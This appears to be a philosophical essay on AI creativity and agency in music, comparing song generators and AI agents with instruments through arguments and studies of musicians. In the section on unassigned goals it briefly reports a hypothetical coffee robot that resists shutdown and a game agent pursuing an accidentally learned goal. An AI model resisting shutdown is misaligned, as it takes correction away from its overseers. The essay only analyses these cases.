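Franceschelli and Musolesi also argue that agents cannot reach what Boden calls *transformational creativity*. Most creative work combines familiar ideas or explores what the rules of a style allow. Transformational work changes the rules, so people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Wiggins (2019) gives two musical examples in *A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems*. New tunings in Bach's time let keyboard players use every key, and Schoenberg later deliberately wrote music with no central note.

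Franceschelli and Musolesi think agents cannot make transformational changes, such as a new kind of non-Euclidean geometry or an unprecedented artistic style, because an agent's model has learned the patterns of human language and chooses from within them. An agent can write new tools for itself, but it writes them with the same model. They say language models can prove new mathematical theorems from established premises but cannot come up with original premises.

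One of Franceschelli and Musolesi's examples comes from theoretical physics. GPT-5.2 simplified a set of expressions, spotted a pattern in them and proposed a general formula that was new to the field. Another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it formally. They consider this closer to extending known patterns than to going beyond them.

They may be right about the formula, but that would not show that agents *cannot* go further. They say agents cannot because agents trained on human language remain subject to human limits. But people invented non-Euclidean geometry, so human limits would not rule out transformational creativity.

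It would also be hard to tell whether an agent had achieved transformational creativity. A proof can introduce a way of thinking that transforms its field without changing the axioms, so mathematicians would have to judge the proof by its ideas. They would also have to work out which ideas came from the agent and which from the people guiding it. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that testing for transformational creativity may be an unsolvable problem, which is a good reason not to say that agents can't have it.

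Even a clear case of transformational creativity would be very weak evidence about whether an agent has its own goals. An agent could transform mathematics or music while doing exactly what someone asked, and an amateur guitarist who plays the same three chords every evening plays for their own reasons without transforming anything.

### Goals that nobody assigned

The agent writing a quartet chose to check the viola's range without being told to. This was a subgoal, and by Ward and colleagues' definition the agent intended it, because it would have skipped the check if the parts had been certain to be playable. The self-tuning guitar can't choose subgoals, because it has only one goal and one way to pursue it.

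But an agent that chooses a subgoal chooses only how to reach its goal, and the goal here, a quartet, still came from the user. A session guitarist who works out how to give a producer a sparse verse is in a similar position, except that the guitarist also had reasons for taking the job, such as money or a love of playing, and could have turned it down.

Some subgoals go further than a user would want. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot, designed to fetch coffee, that resists being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Nobody assigned it the aim of staying on, but this is still only a subgoal, because the robot would have no reason to resist if the coffee were certain to arrive anyway. Unlike a bacterium's struggle to survive, which serves no one else's purpose, the robot's resistance can be traced to a person who wanted coffee.

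Sometimes a system's goal can't be traced to anyone's values. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that other researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and carried on to the right. Guckelsberger and colleagues contrast goals that come from designers with goals that belong to the system, but this goal seems to fit neither category. The researchers had never wanted the agent to reach the end of the level for its own sake, and it is hard to see why acquiring that goal by accident during training would make it the agent's own.

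A subgoal can become a goal of one's own, at least in people. A child might practise the piano only to please her father. Thirty years later, her father is dead and she still plays every day. She knows her original reason has gone, and she could stop, but she doesn't want to. Playing is now her own goal, even though it began as a means to her father's approval and she never chose it from scratch.

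Researchers could look for something similar in an AI agent. Suppose an agent starts collecting unusual folk rhythms because its user likes them. The user then says they no longer care about the rhythms and gives the agent some time with no task. If the agent stops, collecting them was a subgoal. If it continues only because of an old instruction in its notes, it is more like the agent that kept running to the right. But suppose the researchers deleted that instruction and the agent still returned to the rhythms, acknowledged that nobody wanted them, and gave up other things it could have done in order to collect more. This would be decent evidence that the goal had become its own, in a functional sense that does not require it to be alive. However, Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that an agent that sets its own goals may no longer be a useful tool for creativity.

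## Whether creativity requires an agent

If creativity doesn't require an agent, a song generator could be creative even if it has no goals of its own and no more agency than a violin. AI could then differ in kind from an instrument because it is creative, and people who say it differs because it acts for itself would be wrong about the reason. If creativity does require an agent, we would have to show that the generator is an agent before calling it creative.

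Many philosophers of creativity accept the intentional agency condition, which holds that creativity requires intentional agency. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue against it in *Creativity Reconsidered*. They define intentional agency as acting on goals that the agent consciously represents and desires, so a system that pursued its goals without being conscious of them would not qualify.

### Spilled paint and growing trees

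The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who walks through a studio and accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful painting. The painting is new and valuable, but Gaut thinks the visitor has not been creative, because the result was pure luck. Gaut also considers a tree that grows an elegant and distinctive canopy. The tree has no beliefs or desires, so in Gaut's view it isn't acting at all, and therefore can't be acting creatively.

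The visitor with the paints probably won't seem creative to most people. The reason could be that the visitor didn't intend to make a painting, or that the visitor couldn't make a second good one by the same method. The tree is a useful test of which matters, because it produces good results reliably but without intention. People disagree about whether it is creative. The psychologist Rudolf Arnheim called the arrangement of a tree's branches creative, and *Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) defends the idea that evolution can be creative without being an agent.

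Helliwell points out in *Can AI create with flair* that Gaut's rule about luck doesn't mention intention. It lets artists take advantage of luck and asks only for "at least a relevant purpose". A painter who noticed the spill, liked it and built a picture around it could count as creative. If Gaut's theory requires intention, the requirement comes from what Gaut says about agency, and the spilled paint example does little to support it.

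### The argument from praise

Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes try to explain why creativity needs an agent. The argument in Paul and Stokes's *Attributing Creativity* goes roughly like this:

1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they did.
3. Only agents can be responsible in this way.
4. So only agents can be creative.

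In a later essay, *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul apply the same reasoning to image generators. Snowflakes and sand dunes can be new and beautiful, but water and wind are not creative, because they are not responsible for what they produce. Stokes and Paul conclude only that it isn't clear that image generators are agents.

The first premise is true in a loose sense, but people also praise a wine or a violin's tone without thinking the wine or the violin deserves credit. The argument works only if calling something "creative" gives credit. As evidence, Paul and Stokes offer the sentence "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it", which they think nobody who understood the word "creative" would say. That sentence is odd, but so is "*Guernica* is enormous, but no one is responsible for it", because everyone knows that someone painted it. A melody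 from a song generator would be a fairer test. "This melody is creative, but no one is responsible for it" might be false, but it doesn't sound like a misunderstanding of the word.

Pearson and colleagues note that people also use "creative" for vicious things, such as the design of torture devices. This counts against the idea that the word always expresses praise, but less against the idea that it implies responsibility, since someone who calls a torturer creative is usually blaming the torturer too.

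Some songwriters describe their work in ways that cast doubt on the second premise. In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan quotes Neil Young, who stops writing as soon as he notices himself thinking and starts again when an idea comes out of nowhere. Paul Simon says he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. If such songs are unintended and still deserve praise, then praise doesn't require intention. Kauppinen likewise argues in *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* that poems and paintings can be to an artist's credit, even though the usual theories of praise emphasise effort and control. Philosophers developed those theories mainly for moral cases.

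These examples are good evidence that artists can deserve praise for ideas they did not control, but weaker evidence that creativity needs no agent. Young sits down to write on purpose, and he deliberately stops when he starts to think. Paul and Stokes require only that agency play some non-trivial part in the process. Paul McCartney is a harder case for them, because he has said that the tune of "Yesterday" came to him in a dream. They could answer that the creative process continued after he woke up, when he recognised that the tune was good and wrote words for it. But the tune was already good by then, and it is natural to think that his sleeping mind had done something creative.

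The third premise depends on what "responsible" means. A wet winter can be responsible for a flood, and a violin is partly responsible for the sound of a sonata. Praise requires responsibility in a stronger sense than causing something, so the premise is plausible. But a four-year-old can make up a creative song, and few people would hold a four-year-old fully responsible for what they do. If a limited kind of responsibility is enough, defenders of the condition need to explain what that responsibility consists of and why an AI agent that rejects its own bad drafts couldn't have it.

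### Does the process have to involve an agent?

Paul and Stokes admit that none of their arguments is conclusive by itself, but think that together they make a strong case. Another argument concerns how people justify calling something creative. Suppose Maggie says that Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* is creative, and Phil asks why. She might mention that the painting was new for its time, but she is more likely to describe how Pollock dripped and threw the paint, and what he wanted it to express. Paul and Stokes infer that even when people call a painting creative, they are partly judging how someone made it.

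This is a good argument that the process matters, but a process doesn't have to involve an agent. A biologist who thought evolution was creative would also defend that view by describing a process, in which organisms vary and some leave more descendants than others.

Paul and Stokes also imagine a world whose inhabitants produce their equivalents of artworks and technologies by instinct, as easily as people breathe. They think this world would contain no creativity. That is easy to accept if the inhabitants only ever make the same few objects. But suppose a river changes course and they instinctively build a kind of bridge that none of them has seen. Someone who thinks evolution is creative will probably think the bridge-builders are too. The thought experiment therefore seems unlikely to persuade anyone who disagreed with Gaut about the tree.

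Wearing, in *Creative products and creative processes* (2025), defends the importance of process without relying on agency. Wearing thinks people stop calling a thing creative when they learn that it came about in certain ways:

- Wind and rain carved what looked like a sculpture.
- Someone flailing in the dark produced a painting at random.
- Someone found a solution by following a recipe or checking every item on a list.

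Wearing concludes that the products of generative AI may be original and impressive but are not creative. The examples don't establish this, because a song generator is not the wind, doesn't choose notes purely at random, and doesn't work through a list of every possible song. Wearing also relies on most people's reluctance to call the systems themselves creative. That reluctance may be justified, but Wearing needed to show that it is.

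### Counting the phrase "creative AI"

Several of these arguments appeal to how people use the word "creative", so Pearson and colleagues studied its use. They searched Google's collection of digitised books, up to 2022, for "creative AI" and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". They also searched for these phrases in News on the Web, a collection of 23.5 billion words from online newspapers and magazines since 2010. Use of "creative AI" rose sharply in the books from about 2017, and it also became more common in the news.

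They acknowledge that counting phrases doesn't separate assertions from denials. "Creative AI is a myth" counts the same as "creative AI has arrived", and so does a mention in a neutral report on the debate. They also accept that writers who call AI creative may not have thought much about it. They present the results as suggestive, not as proof.

The counts have other weaknesses. "Creative AI" is often a product category, like "creative software", a phrase people use without meaning that Photoshop is creative. People were also writing much more about AI in general, so "creative AI" would have become more common even if the share of writers who thought AI was creative had stayed the same. Both charts end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they don't cover later usage. Sorting a few hundred randomly chosen recent uses by what the writer meant would be more informative.

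Some philosophers, including Langland-Hassan, call AI creative without supposing that it is conscious or has intentions. This is better evidence than ordinary usage that creativity doesn't require an agent. Defenders of the requirement suspect that ordinary users mistake the software for a conscious agent, but these philosophers can't all be making that mistake. Still, a few specialists arguing for their own theories are not a good guide to what other people mean by "creative".

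### A guitar in open tuning

Langland-Hassan agrees that it makes no sense to praise accidents, but he denies that everything unintended is an accident. His example is a guitar tuned to an open chord. In open G, the six strings sound D, G, D, G, B and D, which all belong to the G major chord, so a child who has never held a guitar can strum it and get a chord that sounds right. The harmony is not an accident, even though the child did not intend it and a guitar has no intentions.

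Langland-Hassan thinks training tunes a neural network in much the same way. The network's connections start at random values, and training adjusts them over thousands or millions of trials until the network's output fits the patterns in its examples. When the trained network writes a chorus that suits its verse, this is far from an accident, even if nothing in the network intended it. He suggests that genes and experience have tuned Neil Young too, and that Young's songs can express this tuning without his intending them to.

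He contrasts trained networks with older programs that follow explicit if-then rules. In his view, whoever wrote the rules must already have had all the interesting results in mind, so the novelty belongs to the writer. The Game of Life is a counterexample, because its explicit rules produce patterns that its maker never thought of. Training may matter for other reasons, but a system doesn't need it to produce such results.

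The chord from a tuned guitar's open strings is an example of something unintended but not accidental. It poses a problem for anyone who wants creativity to separate AI from instruments, because if tuning were enough for creativity, the guitar would be creative too. Langland-Hassan can avoid this conclusion because he also requires creative systems to produce things that are new, surprising and valuable, and the open strings give the same chord every time. But on this view, the song generator differs from the guitar in the range of new and fitting things it can produce, and need not be any more of an agent.

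Comparing a music-generating network to a tuned instrument also makes it less clear who or what deserves credit when the notes fit together. When an open-tuned guitar sounds good, whoever tuned it gets credit for the harmony, and one could similarly credit the people who trained the network. The trainers can't foresee the song, whereas the guitarist knows which chord will sound. But whoever tunes an aeolian harp, which the wind plays, can't foresee its notes either, and they still sound good together because of the tuning.

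Langland-Hassan suspects that an individual perspective may be what AI really lacks. Networks trained on nearly everything on the internet tend not to have a distinctive voice, and he thinks models trained on small, carefully chosen collections might do better. But the improviser jam_bot, which its designers adapted to Jordan Rudess's playing, suggests that this kind of training can give a system a recognisable voice that may still be someone else's.

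### Creative ability

Pearson and colleagues think the tuning account is promising but incomplete. A machine that made one good painting and then broke down might have done so by luck, and a machine that made the same painting repeatedly would not be producing anything new. They propose that to call something creative is to infer that it has a *creative ability*. To have this ability, it must have produced at least one new and valuable thing, and its internal organisation must make it capable of doing so again, in a goal-directed way and not at random.

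Nobody can observe this organisation directly, so people infer it from signs. The most obvious sign is repeated success. Others are variation that isn't purely random, an intention beforehand or a good explanation afterwards, a design meant to produce new and valuable things, and the ability to adapt when something goes wrong. No single sign is necessary. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but she planned it, worked on it for a long time and overcame many difficulties, which is enough to infer that she could have written another good one if she had lived longer.

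This would explain why intention seems so important. A pool player who names a pocket and sinks the ball there gives much better evidence of skill than one who sinks the same ball without saying anything. Intention would likewise be strong evidence of creative ability without being part of creativity itself.

The account can be tried on two instruments and a song generator:

| Sign | Guitar in open tuning | Wind chimes | Song generator |
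|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated new and valuable results | No, the open strings give one chord | New sequences, but all much alike | Yes |
| Variation that isn't purely random | Hardly any variation | Yes, because the tubes limit what the wind can do | Yes, because training sets the odds |
| Intention or explanation | No | No | Doubtful |
| Design for producing new things | No, it needs a player | Arguably | Yes |
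| Adapting to failure | No | No | Usually only when a user asks |

The entry on explanation is doubtful because a system can explain a work without understanding how it made the work. Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written. It replied that it had chosen to rhyme alternate lines, but the poem was in rhyming couplets.

The guitar clearly fails, the song generator does fairly well, and the wind chimes do better than one might expect. Pearson and colleagues could exclude the chimes because a creative ability has to be the main cause of what a thing produces, and the wind is the main cause of the sequence of notes. But if someone hung the chimes indoors and added a motor that struck the tubes at random, the cause of the variation would be inside the device. The tubes would still ensure that the notes go together, but the chimes wouldn't seem any more creative.

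The motorised chimes cannot detect that a sequence is dull and try something else. Adapting to failure therefore seems more important than the other signs. It is also the sign most closely connected with goals, because a system without a goal cannot fail. An AI agent that tests its drafts and rewrites the bad ones shows this sign much more clearly than a generator that revises its output only when its user complains.

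Pearson and colleagues still give goals a role. They use "agent" for any goal-directed system and count the end point of a program as a goal. Their argument, if it works, shows only that creativity doesn't require *conscious* goals, and leaves open whether it requires an agent of some kind. They also count evolution as creative, even though they describe it as blind. If creative ability has to be goal-directed, evolution doesn't seem to have it. If they relax the requirement to include evolution, they will need another reason to exclude the motorised chimes.

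### Approval without credit

Defenders of the condition can accept much of this and still have a good reply. Pearson and colleagues say that calling a person creative usually expresses praise, whereas calling an AI creative expresses only approval, without implying that the AI deserves anything. But the argument from praise was about whether the AI deserves anything. Paul and Stokes could let other people use "creative" for anything that reliably produces new and valuable work, and still maintain that only an agent can earn credit for creating something. They would have to stop relying on ordinary usage but would keep the more important half of their view.

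This reply also limits how far creative ability separates AI from instruments. A song generator may well have this ability when a violin does not. But people approve of good violins too, and if the generator gets only approval, it deserves no more credit for the song than a violin does for a sonata. The ability could still affect how much the user has done. Someone who plays a melody on the violin has at least performed it, while someone who types a request and receives a melody has neither performed nor composed it. That doesn't make the generator the composer, and some philosophers trace the relevant intentions to programmers and users instead.

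Defenders could also insist that agency requires consciousness and that AI isn't conscious. According to Pearson and colleagues, the philosopher McClelland observes that supporters of artificial creativity lose "nothing" by replying that agency doesn't require consciousness, but that this only produces a "dialectical stalemate". Each side can keep its own conception of agency, and nothing a song generator does will show that either is mistaken. Asking the system whether it is conscious doesn't help because, as Langland-Hassan notes, developers build chatbots to discourage users from thinking of them as conscious, so GPT-4's denials are weak evidence.

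The stalemate affects the definition of creativity more than the comparison with instruments. A violin has no goals, either conscious or in the functional sense used by Dennett and by Ward and colleagues. An AI agent that adapts its plans to write a playable quartet has at least functional goals, so it differs from the violin in this respect even if the defenders are right that it isn't conscious and shouldn't be called creative.

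## Agency that musicians and listeners attribute to machines

Attributed agency is the agency that people ascribe to a thing, whether or not it has any. An audience can't see whether the software on stage has goals, so people form an opinion from what they hear, what it looks like and what someone has told them. Although they can be wrong about whether a system has agency, researchers can measure attributed agency by asking them, which makes it easier to study than most other proposed differences between creative systems and instruments.

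Many studies of "agency" in creative work measure the user's *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their outcomes, rather than the agency the user attributes to the machine. A user can feel little control without thinking the machine has agency. For example, someone winding a music box has little sense of controlling the tune, but probably doesn't think the box is choosing it either.

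### What survey respondents say

Moruzzi (2023), in *Creative Agents*, summarises an online survey that 161 people answered in July 2021. Respondents read two short stories, one about painting a picture and one about discovering a vaccine. They rated how much agency and creativity the painter or scientist had shown, and how far each counted as the author of the result. It was a factorial survey, in which the researcher varies the details of a story and checks how the ratings change. The painter or scientist could be a person, an AI or a team of both.

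The more agency respondents saw in a person or an AI, the more creativity they saw and the more willing they were to speak of an author. But they rated AI significantly lower than people on both agency and creativity, even for the same task. When a story described a team, most respondents called the AI a mere "tool" in their comments.

These ratings are better evidence about the ordinary meaning of "creative" than counts of the phrase "creative AI", because respondents had to make a judgement. They suggest that many people connect creativity with agency, as defenders of the intentional agency condition would expect. But ratings can also rise together for other reasons. For example, a respondent impressed by the painter may have given high marks for everything, without thinking that creativity requires agency.

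The stories compared AI with people but not with tools such as paintbrushes. Someone could consider an AI much less of an agent than a painter but much more of one than a brush, and the ratings would not show it. Moruzzi also points out that the survey predates the surge of interest in generative AI. People might answer differently now that they can talk to these systems in ordinary language. Moruzzi thinks this may mislead them into treating the systems as autonomous.

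### One portrait, two descriptions

In October 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the Paris collective Obvious had produced with a neural network, for $432,500. It had expected about $10,000. Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the picture, and seems to have used lightly altered code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer who received none of the money. Christie's nevertheless advertised the portrait as "not the product of a human mind".

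Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, ran two experiments inspired by the sale. In the first, participants read about how a piece of AI art was made and answered four questions about how human-like the AI seemed. Those who scored above the median rated the AI's responsibility at 4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 for those below it.

The second experiment, with roughly 320 participants, tested whether describing the AI differently could change these judgements. Some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and the others read about an AI artist that acted independently. The second group held the human artist less responsible, and held both the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, the second group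 assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist, though the artist still came first overall.

The second description used more human language and also described the AI as doing more by itself, so Epstein and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. They studied only visual art, and recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Still, if rewriting a description without changing the software is enough to change how much agency people attribute to a system, attributed agency can't be what makes the system different from an instrument. It can still have consequences, since a musician could lose credit because of the wording of a press release.

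### Musicians who wanted a tool

Musicians who have played with AI know more about what it does than survey respondents, who only read about it, but studies of these musicians are much smaller. Krol, Llano Rodriguez and Loor Paredes (2025), in *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design*, ran two workshops and a two-week trial to find out what kind of AI musicians would want to use.

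In the first workshop, five trained musicians wrote short pieces from prompts such as "A tarantula unexpectedly falls into your lap". They worked either with each other or with Music Transformer, a model that added new harmonies to what they played on a keyboard. Afterwards they strongly resisted the idea of AI as a collaborator. Some said collaboration needs empathy. One musician welcomed disagreement from another person but thought machines had no right to an opinion.

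They were more open to AI as a tool, as long as they could adjust how much it did. One imagined sliding between an AI that takes over and one that uses only small parts of the musician's idea. Krol and colleagues call this "varying agency". Such a slider would vary the share of the music that the software determines, which is a kind of autonomy and has little to do with having goals.

Six other musicians took part in the second workshop, and they also wanted to control the amount and type of variation. The researchers then built a tool that varies a passage of music by hiding some features of the notes, such as their pitch or length, and using a model called MusicBERT to fill in the gaps. The user decides how many notes to hide and in which bars, and hiding more notes changes the passage more.

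Six musicians, half of them new to the study, used the tool for a total of 35 hours. They mostly picked out fragments they liked and rewrote them. One, a songwriter and producer, wrote in her journal that she had been trying to make the tool fit her usual way of composing. She came to think its greatest benefit was making her give up some control "to make space for something new". Laurie Spiegel had recommended Music Mouse for much the same reason.

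These musicians seem to call a device a "tool" if they have the final say, even when it makes some decisions. They wanted one that would suggest chords they had never thought of. They could consistently call such software a tool and still think it very different from a violin. The researchers recruited them through a university music faculty and personal contacts, and do not claim that other musicians would agree.

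### Six months with imitations of themselves

Another group of musicians grew more receptive to the idea of a machine collaborator. *Co-Creative Spaces* (Thelle and Wærstad, 2023) followed four musicians from Norway and Kenya who spent six months improvising with one another and with software imitations of themselves. The software cut recordings of the group into short slices and sorted them by similarity. During a performance, it took the musicians' playing as input and recombined the slices, sometimes to imitate that playing, sometimes to contrast with it and sometimes independently of it.

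Three of the musicians attended a five-day workshop in December 2021, and all four attended another in May 2022. Thelle led a 20- to 40-minute group discussion each day. At first the musicians complained that the software would not "shut up", and they played odd things to provoke it, as if it were a lab rat. The pianist, Morten Qvenild, said he was far more reluctant to interrupt the singer Labdi Ommes than to interrupt the machine.

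By the second day, Qvenild was wondering whether the musicians should stay silent more often themselves. On the third, the guitarist Bernt Isak Wærstad noticed that he had stopped trying to work out what the software was doing, just as he doesn't try to understand Qvenild's brain when they play together. Ommes said that playing with it was like "talking to a child", because she had to carry most of the conversation. On the fourth day, Qvenild played much less than usual in a duet with the imitation of Wærstad, and everyone agreed that the influence sounded mutual.

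Between the workshops, Thelle and Wærstad revised the software to make its transitions smoother. Qvenild then found it "too polite", so they added a function that occasionally made drastic random changes. The musicians, who had at first tried to influence the software, found this exciting and by the end wanted it to influence them.

Thelle and Wærstad conclude that machines can be co-creators, but only if musicians are prepared to adapt to them. They observe that musicians eventually have to accept what another person plays, but are tempted to keep fixing a partner whose code they can edit. They argue that a machine will remain a tool if its users always feel they can change it. This describes a useful attitude well, but something doesn't become a partner just because its user can't change it. For example, a visiting pianist usually has to accept the concert hall's piano as it is.

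The study is weak evidence that contact with AI generally changes minds in this way. Wærstad, one of the four musicians, was also a developer and co-author, and the project set out to treat the machine as a co-creator. The software also changed along with the musicians' attitudes. The random function shows that a system can easily become more exciting to play with without gaining any judgement.

### A violin with a changing echo

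In *Of altered instrumental relations* (2025), the violinist and composer Halla Steinunn Stefánsdóttir describes extending a baroque violin with neural networks at the University of Iceland. Stefánsdóttir and her colleagues trained seven models on different collections of sound, including her own violin playing, a saxophonist's improvisations, recordings of her great-grandmother and the sound of wind.

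She used most of the models with a program called the Living Looper. An ordinary loop pedal records a phrase and repeats it. With the Living Looper, she held a foot switch while playing, and when she let go, the program continued in the sound of the chosen model, changing the material as it went. She could only partly steer this. She came to experience the whole system as an instrument and a co-creator, and at times as a composition.

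When Stefánsdóttir played quick, high notes into the saxophone model, it returned a watery sound that nobody had expected. A colleague traced it to the training recordings, in which another musician had at one point improvised on the saxophone with water in her mouth.

The loops sometimes collapsed into a hiss, which was roughly the average sound of a model's training data. At a concert in Reykjavík, she first heard the hiss as a disturbance. Later in the improvisation it became a drone she could play along with, and she barely noticed it until she watched the video.

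Stefánsdóttir treats agency as something that arises between a performer and a system, not in either alone. This fits her experience of the hiss, which went from a fault to a part of the music within one concert. But the software collapsed in the same way both times, and only her use of the result changed. Her account is good evidence of what such a system can be like to play, though other violinists might find it quite different.

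### The user's sense of control

How do people feel about their own part when AI does more of the work? Wenting He (2026), in *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation*, tested this with 162 university students in China. Half had at least six years of formal musical training, and the others had two years at most. Each student had 20 minutes to make a 30-second piece on a cyberpunk theme, with one of three levels of automation:

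- At the low level, the AI suggested chords or short continuations, and the student wrote the melody and structure.
- At the medium level, the AI generated short phrases and rhythms for the student to change and combine.
- At the high level, the AI generated the whole piece, and the student could make at most one small edit.

Afterwards the students rated their sense of agency on a scale from 1 to 7. Each average below comes from 27 students.

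| Level of automation | Little training | Six or more years of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.96 | 5.18 |
| Medium | 4.48 | 4.63 |
| High | 3.92 | 3.45 |

From the low to the high level of automation, the average fell by 1.04 points among the less trained students and by 1.73 among the trained musicians. The trained musicians' feeling that the piece was their own also fell more steeply. Wenting He suggests that less effort weakens the feeling of ownership, which in turn weakens the sense of agency. The ratings fit this explanation, but the experiment changed only the level of automation, so it can't establish that the causes run in that order.

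The high level also differed from the others in that the AI wrote more and the rules prevented students from changing much of it. The steep fall may therefore have had as much to do with the editing rule as with the AI. People who use Suno can keep changing a chorus they dislike.

A user's weaker sense of agency also does not mean that the machine has gained any. If the students had received a finished recording by a human composer and been allowed to delete one passage, they would probably have felt little control over the piece too, but nobody would infer that the recording was an agent.

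A system can take more initiative while leaving its users feeling more in control. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) presents a program that asks questions before it makes an image, story or video, and shows a diagram of what it has assumed. If someone asks for a party hosted by a cat, the program might assume that the party is on a patio, and the user can correct this before seeing any picture.

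Eight people from the researchers' own institution, Google, tried the program for half an hour. They rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The averages were 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. All eight said that the questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. However, one participant felt no ownership of the final product because they had picked from the program's options at every step. They no longer knew whether it was what they had originally wanted.

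Wang and Pushkarna treat the results as exploratory because the study had no control group and participants relied on memory to compare the program with other tools. The results are still a reason not to assume that the user and the machine divide a fixed amount of agency between them. They also suggest that people can feel in charge of a process without feeling that they made the result.

### Spawn and the marks of a musician

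Some musicians call software a bandmate but deny that it has a mind. Holly Herndon made the album *Proto* (2019) with two other human artists and a neural network named Spawn. Herndon and her colleagues trained Spawn on recordings of her voice and of an ensemble. They gave it fragments of singing or percussion, and it generated new vocal sounds from them. Herndon edited the results into tracks, sometimes recorded more singing in response, and sometimes fed the edited material back into Spawn.

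Herndon calls Spawn a performer and an ensemble member, and her team refers to it as "she". But Herndon says that Spawn isn't conscious, and that she herself chose which of its performances went on the record. She doesn't consider it a composer because, as she told one interviewer, "I want to write the music!"

In *Musical agency and collaboration in the digital age*, the philosophers Roberts and Krueger ask how seriously to take such descriptions. They identify three marks of musical agency. The first is embodiment, since musicians breathe, strike and pluck, and adjust to one another's movements. The second is emotional expression, the use of pitch, loudness and rhythm to convey feelings. The third is autonomy, which means the artist's choices and intentions govern the music and the artist is responsible for its final form. All three come in degrees. An orchestral player who follows the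 conductor closely has less autonomy than a soloist, but is still a musician.

Spawn has no living body, and it seems to have no feelings to convey and no projects of its own. According to Roberts and Krueger, it can't choose its better results or refine them.

In a factorial survey on embodiment, Moruzzi (2022) found that the physical presence of an artificial system made its work with human artists seem more like a creative collaboration. But a song generator would write exactly the same songs if a company put it inside a robot that sways to the beat. Roberts and Krueger have in mind a living body that feels the music, which motorized arms like those of Shimon, the marimba-playing robot, do not supply.

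Emotional expression is harder to judge from the music alone. A violin doesn't grieve, but it can convey a player's grief, while a generated song can sound just as sad without conveying anyone's grief. Professional singers also perform sad songs when they feel cheerful, but they know what sadness is like, and there is no good reason to think that Spawn did.

Software has changed most in its autonomy. DARCI scored its own pictures and discarded the worst, and an AI agent can test and rewrite a string quartet. These systems still don't take responsibility for a work as an artist does, but they have part of what Roberts and Krueger said was missing. Their remark about choosing and refining results may be true of Spawn, but it isn't true of AI in general.

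### Make-believe in the studio

Roberts and Krueger propose fictionalism, the view that calling an AI a musician is useful make-believe and not literally true. On this view, Herndon isn't simply wrong to describe Spawn as a musician, even if it isn't one. Some philosophers take a similar view of all talk about minds, including human ones, but Roberts and Krueger apply the idea only to artificial systems.

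Make-believe involves acting as well as imagining. People playing a video game imagine that zombies want to kill them and run away, though they know the zombies want nothing. Roberts and Krueger think that Herndon likewise treats Spawn as if it had musical ideas and intentions while knowing that it has none.

Roberts and Krueger think this helps Herndon in two ways. She can take a strange sound seriously as a contribution and respond to it, which may lead to music she wouldn't otherwise have made. She can also try out a different way of being a musician, and she speaks of being able to "morph between human and animal and digital". For this second point, they borrow from the philosopher Nguyen, who argues that games let players temporarily adopt new goals and abilities. Roberts and Krueger acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because people often play games for the sake of the struggle,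 whereas Herndon wants to end up with music.

Once the musicians in *Co-Creative Spaces* treated the software as a partner, they left more room for it in the music and enjoyed the results more, whether or not it actually was one.

It is less certain that Herndon is pretending. She said she considered the work collaborative because any performer interprets a score, so the music comes out slightly differently from how she imagined it. Spawn's output did differ from what she imagined, so if that is all she means by "collaborative", the description is literally true. Roberts and Krueger reply that words like "interpret" already imply more understanding than Spawn has. They also mention that Herndon has talked about "getting lost in the romance" of working with it, which does sound more like make-believe. But they admit relying on one artist's interviews.

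Her behaviour would be better evidence. If she were playing along with the fiction, she might hesitate before deleting one of Spawn's takes but not before deleting a synthesizer part. Qvenild's remark about interrupting Ommes suggests the pretence, where it exists, can be quite shallow.

The make-believe also isn't necessary. The songwriter in the study by Krol and colleagues used software to break out of her habits while thinking of the software as a tool. Fictionalists can accept this, since nobody has to join in a game of make-believe, but it means that some benefits of unfamiliar material don't come from pretending.

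Another risk is that other people won't know it is a game. Herndon understands how Spawn works, but someone who reads that an AI sang on her album may take this literally. Moruzzi worries that careless use of words like "collaborator" for AI hides the work of the people who make these systems possible. The experiments by Epstein and colleagues suggest that it could also reduce the credit the artist gets.

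Knowing that Herndon helped train Spawn on her own voice might have the opposite effect. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. They generally gave a person more credit for good results from a language model personalised on that person's earlier work than for good results from a standard model. If listeners judge music the same way, knowing how Spawn was trained could affect Herndon's credit as much as the word "collaborator" does.

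### Violins, cards and neural networks

Violinists also pretend that their instruments are agents. A player may name a violin, coax it through a difficult passage and complain that it is sulking in the damp. If musicians can pretend this about any instrument, fictionalists need to explain why Spawn should be a special case.

Roberts and Krueger compare Spawn with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards that Brian Eno uses to prompt creative thinking. A musician who is stuck draws a card and reads a cryptic remark. This may lead to a good idea, but the card can't do anything with the idea. Spawn is involved for longer and in both directions, since Herndon can respond to what it produces, feed her response back in and get something different. Roberts and Krueger think this feels much closer to working with a person, which is why people more readily talk about Spawn as if it had thoughts and intentions.

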